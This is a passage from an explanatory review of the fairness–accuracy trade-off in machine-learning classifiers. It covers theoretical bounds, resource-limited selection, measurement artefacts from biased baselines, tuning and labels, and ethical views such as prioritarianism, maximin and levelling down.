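With equal groups, every approval rate in this range costs the same. With a 90/10 split, the cheapest solution keeps the majority's decisions correct and makes all the mistakes in the minority. In general,

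least possible loss = smaller group's share × difference in base rates

If the developer accepts a gap of up to ε in approval rates, ε is subtracted from the difference in base rates in this formula. Allowing a 5-point gap reduces the loss from 15 to 12.5 points for equal groups and from 3 to 2.5 points for the 90/10 split.

#### A lower limit on the groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a related result that also covers imperfect models. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more, which is 15% in the lending example.

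The proof uses the limit behind Tan and colleagues' mean discrepancy. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its rate of positive predictions and its base rate. Under parity, both groups have the same rate of positive predictions. The distances from that shared rate to the two base rates add up to the difference between the base rates if the shared rate lies between them, and to more if it lies outside. The limit applies to every algorithm, with any amount of data.

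Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error doesn't account for the groups' shares of the population, so it is a poor guide to overall accuracy. With a 90/10 split, a 30% error rate in the minority adds only 3 points to overall error. The bound also applies to total error, not to the increase caused by parity. If a model already makes more mistakes than the bound requires, parity may add few or none. To reduce the gap in positive prediction rates on the Adult dataset to 3.2 points, a perfect model would have to lose about 5.4 points of accuracy, but Zhao and Gordon's imperfect neural network lost only 0.9.

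#### The cost of each changed decision

Parity reduces accuracy less for an imperfect model than for a perfect one, because many of an imperfect model's decisions are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying, rejecting them is wrong 45% of the time and approving them is wrong 55% of the time. Approving 100 such applicants instead of rejecting them therefore adds 10 expected mistakes. With perfect prediction, approving 100 applicants who will default adds 100 mistakes.

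Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived a general formula for the price. If *p* is a person's probability of having a positive label, given everything the model knows about them, the formula for overall accuracy becomes

price of fairness = average over the population of |2*p* − 1| for people whose decision changes, and 0 for everyone else

When the model has access to group membership, using a different threshold for each group achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy. The lender approves the most promising of the rejected applicants in one group and rejects the least promising of the approved ones in the other. When the model does not have access to group membership, the best threshold depends on how likely a person is to belong to the favoured group, given their features. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*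 (2025) extends this kind of correction to several attributes at once.

Menon and Williamson also showed that the loss of accuracy depends on how closely the label aligns with group membership. In one of their examples, people are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and everyone above 0 has a positive label. If one group consists of everyone above 0, group and label are identical, and the formula for perfect prediction gives a loss of 50 percentage points. If the group consists only of people above 0.5, it makes up a quarter of the population. All its members are positive, compared with a third of everyone else, so the loss falls to 0.25 × 66.7 = 16.7 points.

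Menon and Williamson proved that when unfairness is measured as the difference in positive rates between groups, each further improvement in fairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the accuracy–fairness frontier for real datasets from soft labels, which give the probability of a positive answer instead of a yes or no.

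Adjusting a model that is already nearly fair can make it less fair. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations in areas including lending, criminal justice and healthcare. The thresholds reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the initial gap in positive rates was above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points.

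### Why equal counts and equal opportunity can be cheaper

Equalising the number of training examples from each group does not require equal approval rates. In the lending example, a balanced training set with 1,000 people from each group would still contain 500 positive labels from group A and 200 from group B. A model that predicts perfectly can fit both groups without moving their approval rates closer together. Unequal base rates alone therefore do not mean that balancing the counts must lower accuracy.

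Equalising the labels as well means the model learns from data in which the groups' base rates are artificially equal. Its predictions can then move away from each group's true rate, as Ionescu and colleagues found with Kamiran and Calders's weights.

Equal opportunity does not conflict with differences in base rates between groups. A lender with perfect predictions already satisfies it, so the requirement does not lower the lender's accuracy. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that requiring equal accuracy across groups is also compatible with perfect prediction.

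When prediction is imperfect, equal opportunity can still reduce accuracy. Suppose a lender's most accurate model approves 90% of the people who would repay in one group but only 60% in the other, because the second group's records are less informative. To equalise these rates, the lender has to approve more doubtful applicants in the second group, reject more good ones in the first, or both. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues showed that the most accurate way to do this is again to adjust the threshold for each group.

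### How limited resources change the price

The parity calculation above lets the lender choose how many people to approve. With a 90/10 split, perfect prediction leads to approval of 47% of applicants, while the cheapest form of parity approves 50%. If the budget fixes the total, the lender can only change who gets a loan. Under perfect prediction, the loss then depends on the size of the budget:

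| Fraction of applicants the lender approves | Accuracy lost through parity |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0 points |
| 35% | 3.0 points |
| 47% | 5.4 points |
| 60% | 0 points |

If the lender has the budget to approve 15% of applicants, it can give every loan in both groups to someone who will repay. At 60%, it can approve everyone who will repay, and the extra loans go to people who will default, whichever group they belong to. At 47%, parity requires the lender to reject people who would have repaid, equal to 2.7% of all applicants, and approve the same number who will default. This matches Bandi and Bertsimas's formula for relabelling, which also keeps the total number of positives constant. With a budget for three more loans per 100 applicants, the lender could approve everyone who would repay in both groups and maintain parity.

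*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases as swaps, in which one person gains a place and another loses it. The number of swaps cannot exceed the number of places, the number of people without a place, or the size of the smaller group. Each swap can add at most two mistakes, so the loss of overall accuracy is at most twice the smallest of these three numbers, divided by the total number of people. (The paper gives half this limit, which allows for only one mistake per swap.) If a programme selects 2% of people, fairness can lower overall accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

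Even when overall accuracy falls only slightly, the programme can select many more of the wrong people. Precision, the fraction of selected people whose true label is positive, is often a better measure when places are scarce. If half of the 2% of people selected were replaced by people who did not need help, precision could fall by 50 percentage points while overall accuracy fell by only 2.

Goethals and colleagues tested six datasets and averaged the loss of precision over every selection rate from 1% to 100%. The average loss ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 points under demographic parity and from 0 to 1.4 points under equal opportunity. The largest loss under parity was on CelebA, the dataset where the model ranked people best. The loss there under equal opportunity was only 0.9 points.

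The researchers also changed one property of the Adult data at a time. A smaller difference in base rates or a smaller disadvantaged group reduced the loss of overall accuracy. Adding noise to everyone's features also reduced it, because the model then had less accuracy to lose. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's features increased the loss, especially under the equal opportunity criterion.

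### Cases with little or no loss

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, notes that researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. Other work has changed only which people a model selects, without improving the data, and still found little loss of accuracy.

The main example, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020), covers four settings with limited resources. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose needed to prioritise housing inspections, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help students at risk of dropping out. The fourth setting was a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 school fundraising projects.

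The researchers measured fairness by recall, the fraction of people in need whom a programme selects. Equal recall across groups is also called equal opportunity. Before any correction, recall in the Kansas programme was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and some other settings had larger disparities. The researchers used earlier data to choose how many people to select from each group, then tested these numbers on later data. This greatly reduced the disparities. Precision never changed by more than 1 percentage point, and the change was not statistically significant in any setting.

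Precision was a stricter test than overall accuracy here. In El Salvador, the programme would select 10,000 of about 300,000 students. If precision fell by 1 point, 100 more places would go to students who would have stayed in school, and 100 more students who drop out would get no help. Those 200 extra mistakes would lower overall accuracy by only 0.07 points.

Rodolfa and colleagues also tried choosing the best model separately for each group. In Kansas, this was less effective at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population studied. They suspected that with so few people, selection favoured models that had done well by chance. The separate models became competitive when they raised the Hispanic share above 20% by resampling the data.

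They suggested, but did not test, two reasons why improving fairness lowered accuracy so little. When a programme has few places, many people just below the threshold also need help, so replacing one person with another often does not reduce how many people in need it reaches. The features may also have been similarly informative for each group, which would keep the necessary changes small. Goethals and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was small at very low selection rates only if far more people were positive than the programme could select and the model was good enough at finding them.

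## When is a measured loss or gain an artefact?

Researchers usually measure how balancing under-represented groups affects overall accuracy by comparing two trained models on one test set. The result can mislead if the baseline was trained for the wrong population, if the two models were tuned by different rules, or if the data are biased. Any of these can make a loss look like a gain or exaggerate a small loss.

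### A baseline trained for the wrong population

If women make up 5% of the training data but half of the target population, standard training gives them too little weight, so the baseline is less accurate than it could be. A fairness method may then look good only because it happens to give women more weight. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan argue that developers should correct the baseline's group weights before they measure what fairness costs.

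A full correction is not always best, because large weights on a few examples reduce the effective sample size. Asiaee and Aryan prove an upper limit on the model's expected extra loss:

extra loss ≤ *B* × (*w* − *t*)² + *V* × (*w*²/*n*₁ + (1 − *w*)²/*n*₀)

Here *w* is the total weight on the minority, *t* is its share of the target population, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of minority and majority examples. The first term is the bias from training for the wrong mix of groups, and *B* is larger when the two groups affect the model more differently. The second term is the variance, and its bracketed expression is 1 divided by that sample size. *V* is larger when individual examples affect the model more.

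If *s* is the minority's share of the *n* training examples, the expression in brackets also equals 1/*n* + (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀) × (*w* − *s*)². The variance therefore grows as *w* moves away from the training share, while the bias grows as *w* moves away from the target share. The best weight lies between the two:

best *w* = (1 − γ) × *t* + γ × *s*

γ = *V*(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀) ÷ (*B* + *V*(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀))

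This is called shrinkage weighting because it shrinks the correction, moving the minority's weight towards its training share. Suppose the training data contain 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the minority makes up 30% of the target population, and *V* is 90 times *B*. Then γ is 0.5 and the best minority weight is 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%. With ten times as much data, γ falls to 0.09 and the best weight rises to 28%. If the same model is best for both groups, *B* is zero and standard training needs no correction.

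The proof covers models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but not neural networks. It also assumes that only the group shares differ between the training data and the target population. Developers rarely know *B* and *V*, so Asiaee and Aryan try values of γ from 0 to 1 and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data, weighted to match the target population.

#### How a fairness constraint can seem to help

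A baseline trained for the wrong population falls further short of the best available model's accuracy. If this shortfall exceeds the price of fairness plus the fair model's own shortfall from the best fair model, fairness seems to improve accuracy.

For example, suppose the minority's training share is 5%, its target share is 50% and *B* is 0.1. The bias term for standard training is 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.020, or 2 points. If a fairness constraint has the same effect as raising the minority's weight to 30%, the bias term falls to 0.4 points. A constraint that by itself lowers accuracy by 1 point would then appear to improve it by 0.6 points. This calculation only illustrates how the artefact could arise, because it compares upper limits on the loss and the actual losses may differ.

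Asiaee and Aryan looked for this effect in the Adult income data. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 people, 5% of them women, and tested it on a population that was half women. The model with standard training was 74.8% accurate and one with a penalty for violating demographic parity was 76.2% accurate, so the penalty seemed to raise accuracy by 1.4 points. But the model with shrinkage weights was 77.5% accurate, and compared with that baseline, the model with the parity penalty was 1.3 points less accurate.

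Their other results cast doubt on this example:

| Women in the training data | Standard training | Full correction | Shrinkage weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (main test) | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| 5% of 1,000 people | 74.8% | – | 77.5% |
| 1% of 1,000 people | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| 1% of 500 people | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1% of 200 people | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

Standard training was 7.5 points more accurate with 10 women among 1,000 people than with 50, and more accurate still with two women among 200. The paper does not explain this. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right for 79% of a population that is half women. All three models in the 5% test were less accurate than that. Their low scores probably have some cause other than the shortage of women, and the same cause may explain the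 apparent gain from parity.

In the main test, a model with shrinkage weights and almost exact parity was 78.5% accurate, 4.6 points below the corrected model without the parity penalty. Asiaee and Aryan call this loss the true price of parity on these data. But predicting a low income for everyone also satisfies parity and would be 79% accurate, so exact parity need not have lowered accuracy by more than about 4.1 points. The other half a point was lost because the parity model was less accurate than it could have been. Measured against the uncorrected baseline, the loss would have been 4.3 points, so the correction changed the result by only 0.3 points.

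The correction helped more on the COMPAS reoffending data, raising accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8% with a 10% minority share. In a simulation with a training share of 10% and a target share of 50%, the best weight was about 30%, which matches the theory, and full correction did slightly worse than none. The argument for correcting the baseline is sound, but in most of these tests the correction raised accuracy by only a few tenths of a point, and parity still lowered it by several points afterwards.

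### Uneven tuning

Published results for standard training can differ enormously even on the same dataset. On Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.5%. The figure is 57.9% in the work that introduced D3M, by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. Results for the other methods differ less:

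| Method | Idrissi and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 57.9% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 81.2% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 72.5% |

Subsampling seems to raise worst-group accuracy by 3.6 points in one study and by 27.6 in the other, although the subsampled models are only 3.6 points apart.

#### Choosing a model with group labels

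Model selection is one likely source of artefacts. Developers train many versions of a model with different settings, save copies at different stages of training, and keep the version that does best on a validation set. If the validation set has group labels, they can choose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. This choice favours small groups even though the training data and objective stay the same.

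Suppose standard training produces two models, one with 97% overall accuracy and 60% worst-group accuracy, and the other with 95% and 82%. A balanced model has 94.5% and 88%. If the developer selects the standard model by overall accuracy, balancing seems to raise worst-group accuracy by 28 points and lower overall accuracy by 2.5. If the developer selects it by worst-group accuracy, the gain is 6 points and the loss is 0.5. Selecting the standard and balanced models by different criteria can therefore exaggerate both the gain and the loss from balancing.

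In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison across four datasets, group subsampling beat standard training by 5.3 points when they chose every model by worst-group accuracy. If they had chosen the standard models by average accuracy and the subsampled models by worst-group accuracy, the lead would have been 20.9 points, and three-quarters of it would have come from the difference in selection rules.

The number of settings tried also affects the measured gain. On Waterbirds, the five best of 50 combinations of settings had worst-group accuracies from 79.4% to 85.6% for standard training and from 87.9% to 89.1% for subsampling. A smaller search would probably have lowered the best result for standard training more than for subsampling.

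#### Other differences between the two studies

Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also trained different models for different lengths of time. Idrissi and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for up to 360 passes through the Waterbirds data. The standard model they selected had trained for about 257 passes on average. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for at most 20 passes.

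Jain and colleagues also used different settings for different methods. On Waterbirds, the penalty on large parameters was 1,000 times stronger for subsampling, reweighting and group DRO than for standard training. They stopped training these methods at the point with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, but do not say that they did the same for standard training. Their method, D3M, used the same settings as standard training, so its 29-point lead is less likely to come from tuning. But D3M's 87.2% is less than 2 points above the standard model in the other study, so much of that lead may come from a weak baseline.

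The right baseline depends on whether a developer has group labels for a validation set. A developer who has them can select a standard model by worst-group accuracy with no extra effort, and balancing should have to improve on that model. Without group labels, the developer can select only by average accuracy, so comparing balancing with a standard model selected by worst-group accuracy would understate what balancing can add.

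### Biased labels and missing examples

In the cases so far, the labels were correct and the problem was only the mix of groups or the choice of model. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers training data that misrepresent one group's outcomes, and shows that requiring equal opportunity (the same true positive rate in each group) can correct for this.

In a hypothetical example, an advantaged group has 2,700 people and a disadvantaged group has 900. In each group, the best possible rule accepts half the people and is wrong about a third of those it accepts and a third of those it rejects. In the disadvantaged group, it accepts 450 people, of whom 300 are positive, and rejects 450, of whom 150 are positive.

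Suppose two-thirds of the disadvantaged group's positive examples are missing from the training data, while all of its negative examples remain. The people the best rule would accept then include 100 positives and 150 negatives, and those it would reject include 50 positives and 300 negatives. Negatives outnumber positives in both sets, so standard training learns to reject everyone in this group.

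Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that rejects the whole disadvantaged group identifies none of its positives, so it would have to reject the whole advantaged group too, which would add 450 mistakes there. The best rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased data, because it identifies 100 of the 150 remaining positives in the disadvantaged group, the same two-thirds as in the advantaged group.

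| Model | Accuracy on the biased data | Accuracy on the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training: best rule for the advantaged group, reject everyone else | 68.2% | 62.5% |
| Equal opportunity: best rule for both groups | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Reject everyone | 54.5% | 50.0% |

The constraint raises true accuracy by 4.2 points. But a developer who tested both models on data with the same positives missing would measure a loss of 1.5 points.

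#### When the constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl's general result allows for missing positives, missing negatives and positives wrongly labelled as negative. Let *r* be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and η the best rule's error rate. Positive and negative examples from this group stay in the data with probabilities β₊ and β₋, and a remaining positive is labelled negative with probability ν. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

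(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*((1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋) > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)) > 0

The proof first shows that any model that meets the constraint can be changed, without adding errors on the biased data, until it differs from the best rule only by accepting too few people in both groups or too many in both. The number of errors then changes linearly with the size of the difference, so it is lowest at one end of the range, which must be the best rule, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone. The first condition rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out accepting everyone.

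Both conditions hold for any amount of bias of this kind if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one-third. A larger disadvantaged group makes recovery harder because less of the data is accurate. In the example, if the disadvantaged group made up more than three-quarters of the population, the constrained model would reject everyone in both groups.

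The result also relies on strong assumptions. The training data must be unlimited, and the model must be able to apply a separate rule to each group. The best rules must accept the same fraction of each group and have the same error rate, with errors spread evenly. These assumptions make the true base rates equal. Blum and Stangl point out that equal base rates can be realistic, for example when arrest rates differ widely between groups but crime rates are similar.

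If base rates really differ, the best rule may violate equal opportunity. Suppose the best rule in the example accepted only 20% of the disadvantaged group, with the same error rate. It would then identify a third of that group's positives, compared with two-thirds in the advantaged group. Requiring equal opportunity would exclude the most accurate pair of rules and cause a real loss of accuracy.

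Other corrections work in fewer cases. Equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, can correct for missing positives but not for mislabelled ones, because correctly accepting a mislabelled person counts as a false positive. Giving the disadvantaged group's positive examples more weight, until they are as common as in the advantaged group, can correct either problem alone but may fail when both occur. Suppose a group has 300 positives and 900 negatives. If half the positives are mislabelled and two-thirds of the true negatives are missing, the data show 150 positives and 450 negatives. The positive share is still 25%, so the weights do not change, even though half the true positives are labelled negative.

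#### Why the ranking survives

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, found a simpler way to see why recovery is possible. If *p* is the true probability that a person is positive, the biased data suggest a different probability:

apparent probability = (1 − ν)*p* ÷ (*p* + (β₋/β₊)(1 − *p*))

In the example, the true probability is 67% for people the best rule accepts and 33% for people it rejects, but the apparent probabilities are 40% and 14%. Standard training rejects everyone because both apparent probabilities are below 50%. The people the best rule accepts still rank higher, so a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group recovers that rule. Imposing equal opportunity can produce this threshold.

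Sharma and Deshpande proved that when errors are spread evenly, Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They extended the result to error rates that vary between people, and derived conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best rule. For other data and families of models, they require that the most accurate model is already fair and robust, and that the amount of bias meets certain conditions. Fairness constraints therefore improve accuracy most clearly when the true price of fairness is zero but appears higher in the data.

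#### Tests with injected bias

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested fairness methods on data they had deliberately biased. They used Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset and artificial data. They kept 10% to 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive examples and 10% to 100% of its negative ones, in 100 combinations. In separate tests, they changed up to 90% of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unaltered and repeated everything five times.

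Many methods became less accurate and less fair as the training data became more biased. Some that had traded a little accuracy for fairness on the original data became worse than ordinary logistic regression on both measures. Logistic regression trained on the original data was often fairer and more accurate than fairness methods trained on biased data, which suggests that improving how data is collected can matter more than which method is used.

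Three methods remained stable: one that uses Kamiran and Calders's weights, one that repeatedly adjusts its weights during training, and the main algorithm from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, which combines several models at random. A version of that algorithm that picks a single model was very unstable.

Sharma and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error of models trained with Kamiran and Calders's weights, but it is too loose to offer much reassurance. Even with unlimited data and equally common combinations of group and label, the limit is 16 times the lowest possible error. If the lowest possible error is 10%, for example, the limit is 160%.

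These tests provide little evidence that fairness constraints usually improve accuracy when data are biased. Averaged over the 100 combinations, logistic regression without any fairness method often had one of the three lowest error rates. Unlike Blum and Stangl's model, the real datasets have unequal base rates, so the most accurate classifier may not satisfy the constraint. The original labels may also be biased, in which case a classifier that corrected them would score as less accurate on the test data.

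### How biased test labels distort the price

Suppose a test set of 1,000 people includes 10 minority members who are positive but labelled negative. The original model reproduces these labels. A repaired model correctly predicts that all 10 are positive and changes nothing else. True accuracy rises by 1 percentage point, but measured accuracy falls by 1 point, so the measured change in accuracy is 2 points too low.

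When there are only two labels, the general formula is

measured loss − true loss = 2 × (fraction corrected − fraction spoiled)

Both fractions are shares of the whole test set but count only people with wrong labels. "Corrected" means the repair changes a wrong prediction to the right one, and "spoiled" means the reverse. Each such change counts twice because the test records a corrected prediction as a new mistake and a spoiled one as an improvement.

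Biased test labels overstate the accuracy lost when a repair corrects the same bias, and can understate it when a repair moves predictions towards the wrong labels. Random label errors also make losses look smaller. If 10% of binary labels are flipped at random, a true loss of 5 percentage points appears as 4, because measured differences are multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

More test data from the same source cannot fix this, because the new labels would have the same errors. Developers need better evidence about the outcome for at least some people, particularly those on whom the two models disagree.

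### Accuracy and fairness in property taxes

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* describes a large example of accuracy and fairness improving together, but both the baseline and the labels are open to question. US counties tax homes on their estimated market value. When counties have little information about each home, their estimates tend to be too close to the average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive homes pay too little.

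Suppose a county with a 1% tax values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. The first owner pays 1.5% of the home's true value and the second pays 0.9%. If better data change the estimates to $120,000 and $480,000, the owners pay 1.2% and 0.96%. Reducing the valuation errors also makes the tax fairer, because those errors caused the unequal rates.

The researchers studied 26 million home sales in 2,844 counties between 2018 and 2023. They measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between estimates and sale prices, and fairness by how evenly property tax would fall on cheap and expensive homes. In one experiment, they compared models that used three property features with models that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those 908.

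A second experiment added neighbourhood data from the Census Bureau, such as income and education, to counties' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened.

The researchers added features instead of changing the mix of groups, so these results do not show that balancing leaves overall accuracy intact. They also started from weak baselines: a simple model with three property features in the first experiment and counties' existing valuations in the second. Those baselines are realistic for a county deciding whether to improve its methods, but a gain over them does not measure how much accuracy the best available models would lose if they were made fairer. The researchers note that trade-offs may be more common where valuations are already close to the best possible.

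More accurate valuations can also make property tax less fair if the corrections reach only some owners. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can remove real errors, but they mostly lower taxes on expensive homes.

The sale prices themselves may be biased. Earlier research found that appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods as much as 23% lower than comparable homes elsewhere. A model that predicts sale prices perfectly would reproduce any such bias in the market. Adding census data lowered the average valuation in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, which would benefit homeowners there by reducing taxes that are often too high. But if a lender used the same estimates to decide how much those homeowners could borrow,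 the bias would hurt them.

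## Who bears the loss, and when is it justified?

Overall accuracy treats every mistake the same, no matter whom it affects, so a repair that barely changes it can still shift many mistakes from one group to another. Whether that shift is justified depends on how much extra weight the worse-served group deserves and whether it could have gained without anyone else losing.

### From percentages to people

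The running example has 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority. Repairs A and B both help the minority but lower the majority's accuracy. A third repair, C, lowers the majority's accuracy to the minority's 70% and helps nobody.

| Model | Majority errors | Minority errors | Total errors | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 45 | 30 | 75 | 25 points |
| Repair A | 54 | 20 | 74 | 14 points |
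| Repair B | 90 | 15 | 105 | 5 points |
| Repair C | 270 | 30 | 300 | 0 points |

Compared with standard training, repair B causes 45 more errors in the majority and prevents 15 in the minority, so it adds three errors for each one it prevents. But each minority member, whose risk of an error falls from 30% to 15%, gains more than each majority member loses, whose risk rises from 5% to 10%.

These are net figures, so the number of people whose decisions change can be larger.

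### How five ethical standards rank the repairs

Theories of distribution concern how well off people are. Applying them to accuracy losses requires assuming that every error is equally harmful and that a model's accuracy on a group can stand in for how well off its members are.

| Standard | What matters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Total number of correct predictions | A, B, C |
| Prioritarian | Correct predictions, with extra weight for the worse-off | A, B, C if the weight is below 7.2; B, A, C if it is above |
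| Maximin | Accuracy of the worst-served group | B, A, C |
| Sufficientarian | Whether everyone has enough | Depends on the threshold |
| Strict egalitarian | Size of the gap | C, B, A |

Utilitarians want the largest sum of benefits, whoever receives them, so they choose the repair with the fewest errors.

Prioritarians also want people to have more, but they think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit introduces the idea with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap can move either to a city, which would help the second child, or to a suburb, which would help the first. Parfit assigns the children well-being of 20 and 10 in the city and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The city gives the second child 1 unit more and the first child 5 units less, so a parent who chooses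 it because the second child is worse off must count each unit for that child at least five times as heavily as a unit for the first.

The same calculation applies to the repairs. If each correct prediction in the minority counts *w* times as much as one in the majority, repair A scores 846 + 80*w* and repair B scores 810 + 85*w*. The scores are equal when 5*w* = 36, so a prioritarian switches from A to B at a weight of 7.2. Repair B overtakes standard training at a weight of only 3. A developer who never considered repair A could therefore choose B at a weight between 3 and 7.2, where A scores higher.

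A weight of 7.2 is hard to justify by the errors alone, because a wrongly rejected applicant from the majority may be just as badly off as one from the minority. Extra weight for the minority therefore needs another justification, such as its members' higher risk of error before the model decides or their worse circumstances in general.

Maximin means choosing the option with the best outcome for the worst-off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, connect it with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and say it tolerates inequalities that benefit disadvantaged groups. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying the principle to one model's accuracy extends his theory. Under maximin, repair B is the best choice because 85% is the highest accuracy any of the repairs gives the worst-served group. It would remain the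 best choice even if the last 5 points for the minority lowered the majority's accuracy far more than they do here.

Sufficientarians, such as Harry Frankfurt, hold that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level is acceptable. If 80% accuracy is enough, repairs A and B are equally good. If the threshold is 85%, only repair B meets it for both groups. If it is 92%, repair A meets it only for the 900 people in the majority, and repair B meets it for nobody. A higher threshold can therefore favour the less equal repair, at least for a sufficientarian who counts how many people have enough.

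Strict egalitarians care only about equality, so they prefer repair C to both of the others and to standard training.

### The levelling-down objection

Repair C is a case of levelling down, which reduces inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping the worse-off. Few people would defend it, but Parfit's levelling-down objection also applies to more moderate views on which inequality is bad in itself. Those views imply that removing inequality always makes things better in at least one way. Parfit's extreme example is blinding everyone who can see, which would remove an inequality between the sighted and the blind. The objection is that this would not be better in any way.

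Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. These pluralists also want people to be better off, so they can reject repair C overall while still seeing some good in its equality. Suppose a pluralist considers each point of the accuracy gap as bad as a loss of *k* points of overall accuracy. This pluralist chooses repair A if *k* is below about 0.34, repair B if *k* is between 0.34 and 3.9, and repair C only if *k* is above 3.9. Parfit points out that pluralists have no principled way to set such a number and can only say that a particular balance seems right.

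Pluralism does not fully answer the objection. Parfit (2012) argues that a theory should be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse, as well as about the overall verdict. The objection rests on the intuition that an outcome cannot be better in any way if it is better for nobody. Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection, and one way is to reject that intuition. Many people think it is bad if wrongdoers live better than their victims, even if changing this would benefit no one.

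Egalitarians who hold what Parfit calls the deontic view avoid the problem. They think that inequality is not bad in itself, but that people may have a claim to fair treatment. People who are worse off through no fault of their own can then have a claim to be raised to the level of others, without having a claim that others be brought down. The minority in the running example would have a claim to better predictions, which repair C does not give them.

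Levelling down can also have indirect effects, because people may see it as a sign of contempt or support for a group. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld Jackson, Mississippi's decision to close all its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite this as a case in which equal treatment expressed contempt for one group. By contrast, Benton County, Oregon, temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. People are unlikely to see either contempt or support in a drop in a model's accuracy, especially if nobody outside the company knows about it.

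### Do fairness methods level down?

Fairness methods can level down without anyone intending it. A rule such as equal opportunity requires two groups to have the same detection rate but does not set that rate. The developer then picks the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, which tends to lower the rate in one group and raise it in the other.

Suppose a cancer-screening model flags everyone with a risk above 50% and detects a larger share of cancers among white patients than among Black patients. As with loans, changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least. The way to equalise detection rates with the smallest loss of accuracy is therefore to change borderline decisions in both groups, which means missing more cancers among white patients. Raising only the Black patients' rate would require changing decisions further from the threshold, which adds more mistakes. A low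 price of fairness can therefore be a sign of levelling down, where the gap closes partly because one group is made worse off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for this pattern in two widely used software toolkits. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult income data and equalised the rate of positive predictions, the true positive rate or the true negative rate. Each time, the rate rose for the group that had started lower and fell for the group that had started higher. Reweighting the German Credit data with IBM's AI Fairness 360 had the same effect.

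These results do not prove that the losses were avoidable. Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" for losses that are not needed to help the other group, but their tests could not separate those from necessary losses. They also criticise the usual practice of reporting only the gap between groups, because a smaller gap does not show whether one group gained or the other lost.

#### Image classifiers

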